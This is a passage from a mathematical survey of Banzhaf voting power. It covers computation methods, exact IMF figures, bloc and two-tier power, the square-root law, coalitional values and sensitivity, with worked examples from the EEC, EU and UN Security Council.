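They avoid overlaps because the derivative of two parts joined by ⊕ equals their derivatives joined by ⊕. The formula for an ordinary "or" is much longer.

If France votes yes, f becomes E_2(G, I) ⊕ E_1(G, I) × BN. If France votes no, all three large states can't vote yes, so only E_2(G, I) × BN remains. Combining the two gives

∂f/∂F = E_2(G, I) × (1 ⊕ BN) ⊕ E_1(G, I) × BN

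The first part is 1 if Germany and Italy both vote yes and at least one of Belgium and the Netherlands votes no, which covers 1 × 3 = 3 combinations. The second is 1 if exactly one of Germany and Italy votes yes and Belgium and the Netherlands both vote yes, which covers 2 × 1 = 2, so France's count is 5. For Belgium, the derivative is E_2(F, G, I) × N, which is 1 in three combinations.

Rushdi and Rushdi report the counts as 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 0, half the correct figures for a body of six. Luxembourg's vote never affects f, so it does not appear in the formula, and the calculation covers only the other five states. In the full body, each combination of their votes occurs twice, once with Luxembourg voting yes and once with it voting no. The halved counts still give the right normalized indices, but dividing them by 2^5, the usual divisor for six voters, gives half the correct absolute indices.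 France's would be 15.6% instead of 31.25%.

The vector of normalized indices in the same paper also has a misprint. It shows 5/21 for two states and 3/21 for three, which adds up to only 19/21. The correct figures are 5/21 for each of the three large states and 3/21 each for Belgium and the Netherlands. The 1973 figures have neither problem. Every state has some power under the 1973 rule, and Rushdi and Rushdi's counts of 53, 29, 21 and 5 match the count by types.

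The method saves work for the same reason as the type formula. A function like E_2(F, G, I) depends only on how many of the three states vote yes, so a binomial coefficient gives the number of combinations. Making the parts disjoint takes extra work. For 1973, Rushdi and Rushdi use five products to describe when the smaller states have the 11 votes that three large states need to win. But the method starts from a list of winning coalitions and requires no weights. It also connects voting theory to reliability engineering, where the Birnbaum importance of a component measures how often the component decides whether a system works.

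### Counting by total votes

For weighted rules with only k different weights, Aziz and Paterson group voters by weight and use binomial coefficients, which gives the type formula with weight classes in place of types. They put the running time for n voters at about k(n/k)^k steps, which grows with the square of n when there are two different weights.

Aziz and Paterson give an explicit formula for the case where one voter has weight a and the m others each have weight b. Let x be the number of b-voters that the special voter needs to reach the quota, and y the number that the b-voters need without the special voter. If both numbers are at least one and y is at most m, each b-voter has C(m-1, y-1) + C(m-1, x-1) swings, and the special voter has C(m, x) + C(m, x+1) + ... + C(m, y-1). Aziz and Paterson print the second term for the b-voters as C(m-1, x), but it should be C(m-1, x-1), because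 if the special voter votes yes, a b-voter is decisive when exactly x - 1 of the other b-voters do too. Under [5; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], x is 2 and y is 5, so each b-voter has 1 + 4 = 5 swings and the special voter has 10 + 10 + 5 = 25.

If the voters have many different weights, but these are moderate whole numbers, it is better to count how many coalitions have each total number of votes, ignoring who belongs to them. Let c(x) be the number of coalitions with exactly x votes. Before any voters are added, only the empty coalition exists, so c(0) = 1. Each new voter with w votes can either join or stay out of any existing coalition, so the new count for x is c(x) + c(x - w).

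Under [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], the number of coalitions with x votes, c(x), is 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 for x from 0 to 5. B has three votes, so the number of coalitions without B that have x votes is d(x) = c(x) - d(x - 3), which is 1 for every x from 0 to 5. B has a swing in a coalition when the other members have 3, 4 or 5 votes in total, so B has three swings.

Some authors present the same calculation with a generating function. In the product of the factors (1 + x^w), one for each voter of weight w, the coefficient of x^5 is the number of coalitions with five votes. Equal weights save some work here too, because n voters of weight w contribute (1 + x^w)^n, whose coefficients are binomial. Matsui and Matsui's version of the recursion adds each group of equal-weight voters in this way.

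The recursion takes about n × q steps for n voters and a quota of q, and later work achieved the same running time for all voters at once. The method is fast when the quota is small, but q can be very large if the weights have many digits, so the recursion does not contradict the hardness results.

Kakimura and Terai, in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (November 2025), reduce the time needed to compute all voters' power to about n + q log q. They take logarithms to turn the product of the factors into a sum, then convert the result back with the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to multiply long polynomials. They also store running totals, so that one subtraction gives the number of coalitions whose vote totals fall in a given range.

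Removing a voter with w votes takes about q/w steps. By symmetry, voters with the same weight have the same index, so the algorithm removes only one voter for each weight. The sum of q/w over all different weights is at most about q log q. This bound would fail for a body with thousands of single-vote members if the algorithm removed each one separately.

Kakimura and Terai divide the swing count by 2^n instead of 2^(n-1), where n is the number of voters, so their Banzhaf index is half of the absolute index. They also count adding two very long numbers as a single step when they calculate running time. Swing counts can have about n binary digits, so the real time can be up to n times longer.

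### Exact figures for the IMF

Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, calculated exact indices for all 188 members of the IMF's Board of Governors. Earlier work had relied on approximations or studied smaller IMF bodies. The members then had about 3.57 million votes in total, and some decisions need 85% of them, so a recursion up to the quota would have to track about three million vote totals.

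Kurz instead started from the coalition of all members and removed voters. A coalition wins if the missing votes are at most 15% of the total, so this calculation needs to track only about 536,000 totals. This cut the time for the basic count from 4.73 seconds to 0.67. To avoid slow arithmetic with very long numbers, Kurz ran each calculation three times, each time keeping only the remainders after division by a different large prime, and then reconstructed the exact counts from the remainders.

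Computing the Banzhaf indices of all members took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor, and computing the Shapley-Shubik indices took less than seven minutes. The Shapley-Shubik calculation is slower because it must also track the number of members in each coalition. Of the 3.9 × 10^56 possible coalitions, about 4.5 × 10^51, or one in 87,000, were winning.

Exact figures matter when voters are nearly alike. When Kurz rounds the indices to five decimal places, several countries appear to have equal power. The exact counts show that only France and the United Kingdom are interchangeable, because they have the same number of votes. At the 85% quota, the United States, with 23% of the votes, had almost the same Banzhaf power as Japan, with 9%, but the two are not interchangeable.

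Sampling makes such distinctions harder to see. A voter's absolute index can be estimated by drawing random sets of the other voters and recording how often the voter has a swing. The typical error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, and two interchangeable voters will usually get slightly different estimates. A heavier voter can even get a lower estimate than a lighter one. Matsui and Matsui show how to correct the order by finding the most likely set of indices in which a heavier voter never has less power than a lighter one. This correction pools neighbouring estimates that are in the wrong order, so it can also give equal figures to voters whose true indices differ.

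### When types help and when they do not

The next table compares the number of coalitions, the number of profiles and the n × q steps of the basic recursion, which depend on different features of the body. The figures for the Electoral College use the electoral votes in Matsui and Matsui's survey, in which the 51 blocs have 21 different weights.

| Body | Voters | Coalitions | Profiles | n × q |
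|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEC Council, 1958 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 72 |
| EEC Council, 1973 | 9 | 512 | 90 | 369 |
| UN Security Council | 15 | 32,768 | 66 | 585 |
| Electoral College, 1990s | 51 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 13,770 |
| IMF, 2016 (85% quota) | 188 | 3.9 × 10^56 | 2.9 × 10^56 | 5.7 × 10^8 |

Counting by type saves the most work when a body has many voters but few types. In the Electoral College, it removes more than 99.99% of the cases but still leaves 11 billion, while the recursion takes fewer than 14,000 steps. In the IMF, France and the United Kingdom are the only voters that share a type. Their four possible coalitions reduce to three profiles, which saves only a quarter of the work. If every voter has a different type, there are 2^n profiles and no saving.

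But the recursion needs weights, which many rules lack. Kurz and Samaniego point out that any system with a house and a senate has two types of voter, and that such rules generally cannot be expressed with weights. If a proposal needs a majority in a house of 435 members and a majority in a senate of 100, there are 436 × 101 = 44,036 profiles, compared with about 10^161 coalitions. A senator has a swing if exactly 50 of the other 99 senators and at least 218 representatives vote yes, which gives an absolute index of about 4.0%. A representative's index is about 1.8%.

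We can adapt the recursion to rules like this by tracking the votes in each chamber separately. Kurz does this for rules that require a coalition to reach several quotas at once. However, the number of combinations of totals grows quickly with the number of quotas.

The nine-voter majority of majorities has no weights either. Each of its three groups is a type, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles instead of 512 coalitions. A voter has a swing if exactly one of the other two group members votes yes and exactly one of the other two groups approves. This gives 2 × 32 = 64 swings among the 256 coalitions of the other voters, which matches the absolute index of 1/4 from the composition axiom.

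Voters with different weights can be of the same type. Aziz and Paterson use the rule [22; 18, 9, 4, 2, 1] as an example of unbalanced weights, in which each weight is larger than the sum of the smaller ones. A coalition wins exactly when it includes the voter with 18 votes and at least one of the voters with 9 and 4, so the rule has only three types, and the swing counts are 12, 4, 4, 0 and 0. For unbalanced weights in general, no two coalitions have the same total, and a method that considers the largest weights first finds all the indices in a number of steps proportional to n.

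Aziz and Paterson also show that small differences in weight can remove this advantage. Weights such as 27, 27, 9, 9, 3, 3, 1, 1 come in equal pairs, so grouping by weight gives 81 profiles instead of 256 coalitions. If we multiply all the weights by a large number, add a few votes to one member of each pair, and include one more voter with a single vote, the members of each pair still have almost the same weight. But deciding whether the single-vote voter is powerless becomes as hard as deciding whether some of the extra votes add up to a given total, another standard hard problem. Exact counting can therefore be as hard with nearly equal weights as with completely different ones.

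### Models that vote alike

The same idea appears in machine learning, where several classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes, can vote on the answer. Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (October 2026), calculate how much each classifier contributes to such a vote. For any one test case, classifiers that choose the same answer are symmetric, so they have the same value.

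In their game, a group of classifiers scores 1 if the correct class gets the most votes, 0 if a wrong class does, and a fraction if the two tie, since ties are broken at random. This is not a simple voting game, because scores can be fractions and adding a classifier that gives a wrong answer can lower the score, so classifiers can have negative values.

With two classes, the only types are the classifiers that are right and those that are wrong. A new member changes the score of a non-empty group only by creating or breaking a tie, which changes it by half a point. Let n be the number of classifiers and m the number that are wrong. The Banzhaf values are

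[C(n, m) + 1] / 2^n for each correct classifier, and -[C(n, m) - 1] / 2^n for each wrong one

If two of three classifiers are right, each of those two has a value of 1/2 and the third has a value of -1/4. With more than two classes, each wrong answer defines its own type of voter. Sarpe and colleagues use generating functions to count the groups in which particular answers tie for the most votes. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of classifiers and at most with the square of the number of classes.

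A classifier's overall value is its average over all the test cases. Two classifiers can be symmetric in one case but not in another, so their overall values usually differ. Sarpe and colleagues used these values to choose which classifiers in a group to keep. In one experiment, the classifiers were 22 differently worded prompts for an image-recognition model. Smaller groups of the highest-ranked prompts were generally more accurate than all 22 together, and they were at least as accurate as groups chosen by each prompt's individual accuracy.

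## Three ways to measure the power of a group

Many questions about voting power concern groups, such as the smaller states in a council, the members of a party or the citizens of one country. There are three natural ways to extend the Banzhaf index to a group. One can add up the members' indices. One can treat the group as a bloc, whose members always vote together, and calculate the bloc's index. Or one can suppose that the members first vote among themselves and then all vote for the result, and calculate the power that this two-tier rule gives each of them. The three methods can give very different figures, even if all the members are interchangeable.

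### The ten elected members of the Security Council

If abstention is ignored, the ten elected members of the UN Security Council have 840 swings in total, while each permanent member has 848. The elected members' absolute indices sum to 0.0513, compared with 0.0518 for one permanent member. Rushdi and Rushdi therefore describe the Council's power as six shares, one for each permanent member and one for the rest of the world.

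The sum of the elected members' Banzhaf powers is the average number of them who could reverse the result by changing their own vote, not the chance that the group can decide the result. An elected member can reverse the result only if all five permanent members and either three or four elected members vote yes. This happens in 330 of the 32,768 possible divisions, or 1.0%. If three elected members vote yes, each of the other seven is decisive, and if four do, each of those four is. An average of about five elected members are decisive in these divisions, which gives the sum of 0.0513.

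If the ten always vote together, a proposal needs the bloc and all five permanent members, so the rule is unanimity among six voters. Each has an absolute index of 1/32, the chance that the other five all vote yes.

| Elected members | Absolute index of each permanent member | Absolute figure for the ten | Normalized index of each permanent member | Normalized figure for the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
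| Vote separately | 0.0518 | 0.0513 (sum) | 16.7% | 16.5% (sum) |
| Vote as a bloc | 0.0313 | 0.0313 | 16.7% | 16.7% |

When the ten elected members vote as a bloc, the normalized shares hardly change, but the absolute figures fall by about 40%. A permanent member is decisive when the other four permanent members vote yes, which has probability 1/16, and the elected members supply at least four yes votes. If each elected member votes yes independently with probability one half, they supply those votes 83% of the time. A bloc supplies them only half the time, so the permanent member's index falls from 0.83/16 to 0.5/16.

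### Why sums work for two voters but not for three

By the merging property, a bloc of two voters has an absolute index equal to the sum of its members' indices. This does not hold in general for larger blocs. Under simple majority with three voters, each has an index of 1/2, and the sum is 3/2, but the index is a probability and cannot exceed 1. When two of the three merge, their bloc has an index of 1 and the third voter has no power, so the third voter adds nothing by joining the bloc.

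A bloc's index is the sum of the power each member has when it joins. Once two voters merge, they can no longer disagree, so a third voter's power stays the same only if that voter is decisive as often when the two disagree as when they agree. Otherwise, the third voter adds a different amount of power to the bloc than it had before the merger.

If the elected members of the Security Council join the bloc one at a time, the first four each add 84 swings, measured out of 16,384. The next three add 80, 64 and 32. The last three add none, because a bloc of seven already has the four elected votes that a proposal needs, and the three members outside it cannot reach four without it. The bloc's total is 512 swings, or 1/32.

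A bloc can also have more power than the sum of its members' separate powers. In the 1973 Council of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands had 29 swings each out of 256 and Luxembourg had 5, so their indices summed to 63/256, or 0.246. If Belgium and the Netherlands merge, they have ten votes, as many as a large state. Luxembourg's index then doubles from 5/256 to 10/256, because any four of the five ten-vote members now leave a proposal one vote short. The full Benelux bloc has an index of 68/256, or 0.266.

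Felsenthal and Machover's *Enlargement of the EU and Weighted Voting in its Council of Ministers* uses the same bloc to warn against adding indices, but gives the bloc's index as 0.2031. That figure must be a mistake, since a bloc of only Belgium and the Netherlands would have an index of 58/256, or 0.227, and taking over another voter's votes never reduces a voter's absolute index.

### Voting inside the group first

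A bloc's index does not show how much influence each member has. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, argue that the bloc's influence is a probability and cannot be divided among the members. A member influences the outcome only by influencing how the bloc votes, so the member's influence depends on the bloc's internal voting rule.

A member decides the final outcome if two things happen together. The member must be decisive in the group's internal vote, and the group must be decisive in the council. The first depends only on the votes of the other members of the group, and the second only on the votes of people outside it. Under the coin-toss assumption these are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

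member's power = power inside the group × group's power in the council

The formula calculates the group's power in the council as if every other voter there were equally likely to vote yes or no. If one of those voters is itself a group, exactly half of its coalitions must therefore win. An odd-sized group that decides by simple majority meets this condition, and so does an individual voter. The member's own group does not have to meet it, because whether that group is decisive in the council does not depend on its own vote.

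The Security Council is already a two-tier rule of this kind. It works as if the ten elected members held an internal vote, in which four yes votes were enough, and then voted as a bloc. An elected member's power inside the group is 84/512, and 84/512 × 1/32 = 84/16,384, the same index as before. The elected members could instead agree on a stricter internal rule:

| Yes votes needed among the ten | Chance that the group votes yes | Swings of each elected member | Swings of each permanent member |
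|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (present rule) | 83% | 84 | 848 |
| 5 | 62% | 126 | 638 |
| 6 | 38% | 126 | 386 |

With an internal majority of six, each elected member would have 50% more power than now, while each permanent member would lose more than half of its power. The product formula is correct for the elected members in every row. A calculation that treated the group's vote as a coin toss would always give a permanent member 512 swings, which is wrong in all three rows.

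The second row also covers a Council in which proposals need ten votes instead of nine. The elected members would then have 1,260 swings together, against 638 for one permanent member, so the near-tie between 840 and 848 is a coincidence that depends on the present quota. If the ten voted as a bloc, they would have the same index as a permanent member under either quota.

### Who gains from forming a bloc

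Each voter in the nine-voter majority of majorities has an index of 0.25. Under simple majority among the same nine voters, each would have 70/256, or 0.273. Everyone is therefore slightly worse off with groups than without them, but the first group to form still gains:

| Groups of three that vote as blocs | Power of each bloc member | Power of each independent voter |
|---|---|---|
| None | none exist | 0.273 |
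| One | 0.391 | 0.156 |
| Two | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Three | 0.250 | none exist |

The first three voters to form a bloc increase their power by more than 40%, mostly by taking power from the others. Three of the remaining voters can then raise their own power from 0.156 to 0.250 by forming a second bloc. The second bloc removes the first bloc's advantage and leaves everyone with less power than at the start.

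Felsenthal and Machover ask when all the members of a bloc can gain from it. Two voters can never both gain, because their bloc's index is only the sum of their separate indices, and the possible internal rules either give each of them half of it or give one of them everything. Three voters can always avoid losing power by deciding by majority among themselves if two of them have equal indices and the third has no more than they do. All three then gain unless the third becomes powerless when the other two merge. Under this rule, each Benelux country in 1973 would have had an index of 1/2 × 0.266 = 0.133, compared with 0.113 for Belgium and the Netherlands and 0.020 for Luxembourg without the bloc.

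A bloc can have a higher index than the sum of its members' indices and still leave a member with less power. In the 15-member EU Council of 1995, Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had absolute indices that added up to 0.195, and a bloc of the three would have had 0.198. For none of them to lose power, the bloc's internal voting rule would have to give Germany an index above 1/2, the Netherlands one above 1/4 and Luxembourg one above zero, and no three-member rule does this.

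The normalized index is especially misleading here. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, two critics of power indices, asked why Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece would vote as a bloc in that Council, since their combined normalized index would fall from 0.322 to 0.247. Felsenthal and Machover point out that the four countries' absolute indices add up to 0.325, while the bloc's would be 0.356. If the bloc decided its vote by a majority of three out of four, each country would have an absolute index of 3/8 × 0.356 = 0.133, more than even Italy had before.

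### Rules with several levels

The product formula extends to any number of levels. Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald (2024), in *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games*, study tree-shaped voting rules, with voters at the ends of the branches and a vote at every junction. Earlier work multiplied together a voter's power at each level without stating when this is valid. Randolph and colleagues identify the condition, which they call balance, as the requirement that for every coalition, either it or its complement wins, but not both.

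Balance is sufficient for the formula to hold, but not necessary. Suppose two groups of three voters each decide by majority, and a proposal needs the approval of both groups. This rule is not balanced, because a coalition that controls only one group loses and so does its complement. The formula still gives each voter's correct index, 1/2 × 1/2, because each group is equally likely to vote yes or no.

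For other cases, Randolph and colleagues define an extended index. It weights each combination of votes by neighbouring groups by the number of ways the groups' members can produce it, instead of treating all combinations as equally likely. Multiplying the extended indices along a voter's branch always gives the exact Banzhaf index. For the permanent members of the Security Council, this weighting gives the correct count of 848 swings instead of 512. If each junction joins at most K branches, calculating the index for all n voters in a tree with d levels takes about n × d × K × 2^K steps, compared with about n × 2^n for a full count.

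They tried the method on sentences from customer reviews. Each word was a voter, and the result was whether a program classified the text as positive. For ten-word sentences, the full count took 700 seconds, the extended index 5.8 seconds and the simple product 4.3 seconds. The extended index was closer to the full count than the simple product was, but it was not exact, because the sentiment of a sentence does not always follow from the sentiments of its phrases.

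### Penrose's square-root law

In a large group that decides by simple majority, a member's internal power shrinks with the square root of the group's size. Suppose the group has n = 2m + 1 members. A member is decisive when the other 2m split evenly, which has probability C(2m, m)/2^(2m). Stirling's formula says that k! is about √(2πk) × (k/e)^k for large k. Applying it to (2m)! and to m! gives

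C(2m, m) = (2m)!/(m!)² ≈ 2^(2m)/√(πm)

so the probability is about 1/√(πm). Since m is about n/2, this is about √(2/(πn)).

With nine voters, the approximation gives 0.266, close to the exact value of 0.273. With a million voters, each has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of being decisive. Making a group four times as large halves each member's power.

Felsenthal and Machover use this law to correct the common mistake of dividing a representative's power by the number of people represented. In 1995, Luxembourg had an index of 0.0229 in the EU Council and about 400,000 people, so division would give each of them about 0.00000006. The product formula gives about 0.00126 × 0.0229, or 0.00003, which is 500 times as much. This factor grows with the square root of a country's population.

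By this law, a citizen of a group with n members has a power of √(2/(πn)) times the representative's power in the council. Citizens of groups with different sizes therefore have equal power if their representatives' powers are proportional to √n. If three constituencies have 1 million, 4 million and 25 million people, their representatives should have council powers in the ratio 1 : 2 : 5. If the ratio were 1 : 4 : 25, a citizen of the largest constituency would have five times as much power as a citizen of the smallest.

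The rule applies to power in the council, not to votes. Simulations by Chang and colleagues did not support Felsenthal and Machover's expectation that, even with a quota well above one half, votes could serve as a proxy for power in a large council. Designers of a council should therefore calculate the power indices. The argument also assumes that citizens vote independently. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reviews research that found proportional weights fairer if opinion is polarized between constituencies.

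Randolph and colleagues' example from Slovenia shows the effect of the square root. In their model, citizens elect local councillors, who elect a national councillor, and the 40 national councillors vote on laws. Velenje had 10,039 voters and 33 local councillors, and Ljubljana had 65,041 voters and 45 local councillors.

| Level | Velenje | Ljubljana |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen in the local election | 0.0080 | 0.0031 |
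| Local councillor in choosing the national councillor | 0.140 | 0.120 |
| National councillor in the National Council | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Citizen in the National Council | 0.00014 | 0.00005 |

A voter in Velenje has about three times the power of a voter in Ljubljana. Randolph and colleagues suggest that the sizes of the local councils may explain this, but the councils account for only a factor of 1.17. The remaining factor of 2.55 is the square root of the ratio of the two electorates, because the model gives each city one national councillor. Randolph and colleagues also treat the National Council as balanced, although a 20–20 split and its mirror image both defeat a proposal. This does not affect the result, because no other group votes alongside the National Council.

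### The best size for a bloc

A larger bloc has more power in the voting body, but each of its members has less influence within the bloc. Leech and Leech (2006), in *Voting power and voting blocs*, calculated how these effects balance in a body of 100 members that needs 51 votes to act. Each bloc decides by internal majority, and all other members vote independently. Without blocs, every member has an index of 0.080.

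With one bloc, a member's power is greatest when the bloc has 13 members. This bloc has 13% of the votes but is decisive 83% of the time. Each member has an internal power of 0.226 and a total power of 0.188, more than twice as much as without the bloc. An independent member's index falls to about 0.03, and it is close to zero once the bloc has more than about 20 members. Small blocs do better with an odd number of members than an even one, because a member has the same internal power in a bloc of four as in a bloc of five, but the bloc of five has more power outside.

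A rival bloc changes the bloc size that gives each member the most power. That size is 21 if the rival bloc has 10 members, 31 if it has 20, and 49 if it has 40. The greatest possible power per member falls from 0.188 with no rival bloc to 0.114 with a rival bloc of 40.

Two blocs of similar size largely offset each other's votes, which can make independent members more powerful than bloc members. Members of a bloc of 20 would have more power outside it once a rival bloc reaches 26. Leech and Leech also found that the larger of two unequal blocs tends to attract members and the smaller to lose them. Two equal blocs both tend to grow if they have fewer than 33 members and to shrink if they have more. These results describe only what members would gain by moving, not whether a bloc would accept them.

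The product formula does not work for the Shapley-Shubik index. The political scientist William Riker mistakenly used it in a 1959 study of whether French deputies changed parties to gain power, dividing each party's index by its number of deputies. Leech and Leech illustrate the error with the US Electoral College, where the same division gives a Californian an index of 4.4 billionths instead of the correct 7.8 billionths.

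### Dividing a bloc's power among its members

Some applications need the members' individual figures to add up to the bloc's index. Alonso and Fiestras proposed a measure that does this, the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf value, in *Modification of the Banzhaf value for games with a coalition structure* (2002). It applies when every voter in the body belongs to a group, and some groups may have only one member.

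Every other group tosses one coin and votes as a bloc. The members of voter i's own group then join the yes side one at a time, in random order, and voter i's value is the chance of being the one who turns the coalition into a winning one. If there are m groups, and i's group has g members, the value is

the sum over all R and T of [1/2^(m-1)] × [t!(g-t-1)!/g!] × [v(Q with T and i) - v(Q with T)]

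Here R is a set of other groups, Q contains all their members, and T is a set of t other members of i's group. The value therefore uses the Banzhaf index between groups and the Shapley-Shubik index within them. When the group is decisive, exactly one member completes the winning coalition, so the members' values add up to the bloc's index.

*Symmetric Coalitional Binomial Semivalues* (Carreras and Puente, 2011) compares the symmetric coalitional value with the older Owen–Banzhaf value, which uses the Banzhaf index both between groups and within them. Suppose five voters form a group of three and a group of two, and a proposal passes only if all five agree. The two groups are interchangeable as blocs, and each has a Banzhaf index of 1/2. The Owen–Banzhaf value gives 1/8 to each member of the larger group and 1/4 to each member of the smaller, so the groups' totals are 3/8 and 1/2. The symmetric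 coalitional value gives 1/6 and 1/4, so both totals are 1/2.

Interchangeable voters in the same group always have equal symmetric coalitional values, and interchangeable groups have equal totals. But interchangeable voters in different groups can have different values, as the 1/6 and 1/4 show.

The Benelux countries in 1973 illustrate how the value differs from the other measures:

| Measure | Belgium | Netherlands | Luxembourg | Sum |
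|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute index when voting separately | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.020 | 0.246 |
| Power after an internal majority vote | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.398 |
| Symmetric coalitional Banzhaf value | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.026 | 0.266 |

Only the last row adds up to the bloc's index. The middle row adds up to more because two members can be decisive in the same internal vote.

The symmetric coalitional value of each of the ten elected members of the Security Council is 1/320, or 0.0031. Each has an index of 0.0051 now and would have 0.0077 with an internal majority vote. Felsenthal and Machover's objection to dividing influence applies to this value. The value is a reasonable way to split a benefit that the group wins together, but it understates how often an elected member could change the outcome.

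The choice of measure can change which alliance appears to give a party more power. Carreras and Puente discuss the Catalan parliament elected in 2003, where the left-wing nationalist party ERC could form a majority either with the nationalist alliance CiU or with the Socialists and the smaller ICV, and chose the left-wing majority. The Owen value, which uses the Shapley-Shubik index at both levels, gives ERC more power with CiU (0.417) than with the left (0.389). (Carreras and Puente print 0.5 for the alliance with CiU, but the parties' seats and the definition give 0.417.) The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf value gives ERC more power with the left (0.417) than with CiU (0.375). Carreras and Puente also replace the fair coin with one that lands on yes with any probability p, and find that the better partner for ERC depends on p.

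## Comparing power between voting bodies

When voters form a bloc, they turn one voting body into another, so measuring what they gain means comparing two bodies. The same is true of asking whether a country lost power when a council grew, or whether a seat on a small committee gives more power than a seat on a large one. Not every Banzhaf figure is suitable for such comparisons.

The choice of measure matters less within one voting body, because the ratio of two voters' power is the same for total Banzhaf power, the absolute index and the normalized index.

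### The normalized index

If all n voters in a body are interchangeable, each has a normalized Banzhaf index of 1/n, whatever the rule, because the indices are equal and add up to 1. Nine voters have 1/9 each whether they decide by simple majority or must all agree.

In a nine-voter body under majority rule, each voter is decisive in 70 of the 256 combinations of the other voters' votes, so the absolute Banzhaf index is 0.273. Under unanimity, each voter is decisive in only one of the 256, so the index is 0.004.

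In *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, Machover makes the same comparison for seven voters and likens it to wealth. Two populations of the same size can have the same relative distribution of wealth even though one is much richer. The normalized index describes only the relative distribution of power.

If the voters are not interchangeable, a voter's normalized index can even rise when their chance of being decisive does not. For example, if the body with the rule [6; 4, 3, 2, 1] raises its quota to 10, all four voters must agree. Each then has one swing, an absolute index of 1/8 and a normalized index of 1/4. D's normalized index triples from 1/12, although D is decisive as often as before. B's normalized index stays at 1/4, although B's chance of being decisive falls from 3/8 to 1/8.

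Some works, including *Voting in the European Union* and *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011), nevertheless recommend the normalized index for comparing bodies of different sizes. Felsenthal and Machover warn against this use. Under majority rule, a member of a body of three has a normalized index of 1/3, three times the 1/9 of a member of a body of nine. But their chances of being decisive are 0.5 and 0.273, so the first member has only 1.8 times as much influence.

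The normalized index does have an advantage when a council is part of a larger procedure. In the EU, for example, the Council can usually vote only on proposals from the European Commission. Felsenthal and Machover treat the Commission as an extra voter with a veto. Each Council member keeps the same number of swings, but the number of possible combinations doubles, so every member's absolute index halves. The ratios between members do not change, so one can study the balance inside the Council without modelling the Commission. With the Shapley-Shubik index, these ratios can change. If a voter with a veto joins the body with the rule [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], D's index rises from 1/5 of A's to 3/13.

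### The raw count and the absolute index

Total Banzhaf power is misleading for comparisons between bodies because it increases when powerless voters join. If one powerless voter joins a body, every swing S of an existing voter becomes two swings, S alone and S with the newcomer. Each existing voter's total therefore doubles, although the newcomer has no effect on any decision. Ten powerless newcomers would multiply each total by 1,024. The absolute index stays the same because its divisor, 2^(n-1) for n voters, doubles with each newcomer too.

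Raw swing counts are comparable between bodies with the same number of voters. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (2008) therefore adds voters of weight 0 to the smaller of two bodies before comparing them. Under majority rule, a member of a body of three has 2 swings and a member of a body of nine has 70. Adding six powerless voters to the smaller body raises its original members' count from 2 to 128. Comparing 128 with 70 is the same as comparing the absolute indices, 0.5 and 0.273.

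The absolute index is comparable between bodies because in each of them it is the probability that a member's vote is decisive. Felsenthal and Machover describe a thought experiment that expresses the index as a price. An outsider will gain £1 million if a council passes a proposal and lose £1 million if the council rejects it. The outsider knows the voting rule but nothing about the members' opinions. Buying a member's vote raises the outsider's expected gain by £1 million times that member's absolute index. A vote in a body of nine is therefore worth about £273,000 to the outsider under majority rule and £3,900 under unanimity.

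The comparison covers only the chance of being decisive, not the importance of what the bodies decide. A village committee member with an index of 0.5 is therefore not necessarily more important than a Security Council member with an index of 0.05.

### Sensitivity and simple majority

Sensitivity, the sum of all the voters' absolute indices, measures the total influence a rule gives its voters. Felsenthal and Machover quote Dubey and Shapley, who called it a kind of "democratic participation index". For nine voters, sensitivity is 9 × 70/256 = 2.46 under majority rule and 9/256 = 0.04 under unanimity.

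Sensitivity also measures how often voters get their way. A voter's absolute index is 2r - 1, where r is the voter's chance of being on the prevailing side. Sensitivity is the sum of these indices, so it equals the average number of voters who get their way minus the average number who do not. *A Probabilistic Re-View on Felsenthal and Machover's "The Measurement of Voting Power"* (Birkmeier and Pukelsheim, 2014) calls this difference the expected success margin and shows that no rule has a larger one than simple majority.

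To prove this for yes-or-no votes, suppose k voters say yes and n - k say no. The margin is |2k - n| if the larger camp prevails and -|2k - n| if the smaller camp does. Under the coin-toss assumption, each division is equally likely whatever the rule, so the average margin is greatest if the larger camp always prevails, as it does under simple majority. If n is odd, every division has a larger camp, so every other rule has a lower sensitivity. If n is even, an equal split has a margin of zero whichever side prevails, so rules that differ from simple majority only in equal splits have the same sensitivity.

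Under an equitable rule, all voters have the same absolute index, which is the sensitivity divided by n. With an odd number of voters, any equitable rule other than simple majority therefore gives every voter less power than simple majority would. The same is true of Banzhaf-fair rules. For nine voters:

| Rule | Swings of each voter | Absolute index | Normalized index | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
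| Simple majority | 70 | 0.273 | 1/9 | 2.46 |
| Dhar and colleagues' rule with nine groups of four | 68 | 0.266 | 1/9 | 2.39 |
| Majority of three majorities | 64 | 0.250 | 1/9 | 2.25 |
| Six yes votes out of nine | 56 | 0.219 | 1/9 | 1.97 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 0.004 | 1/9 | 0.04 |

Each loss comes from the divisions in which the smaller camp wins. Under the majority of majorities, four voters defeat five in 54 of the 512 divisions. In each of these, the margin is -1 instead of +1, so the average falls by 2 × 54/512, or 0.21.

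A rule can allow very small winning coalitions and still give voters almost as much power as simple majority. With 729 voters, each voter has an index of 0.030 under simple majority and practically the same under the square-grid rule, because the chance that all the voters in any row and column agree is less than one in a trillion if everyone tosses a coin. The smallest winning coalitions are larger under the rule with six levels of threes, but that rule gives each voter an index of only 1/2^6, or 0.016.

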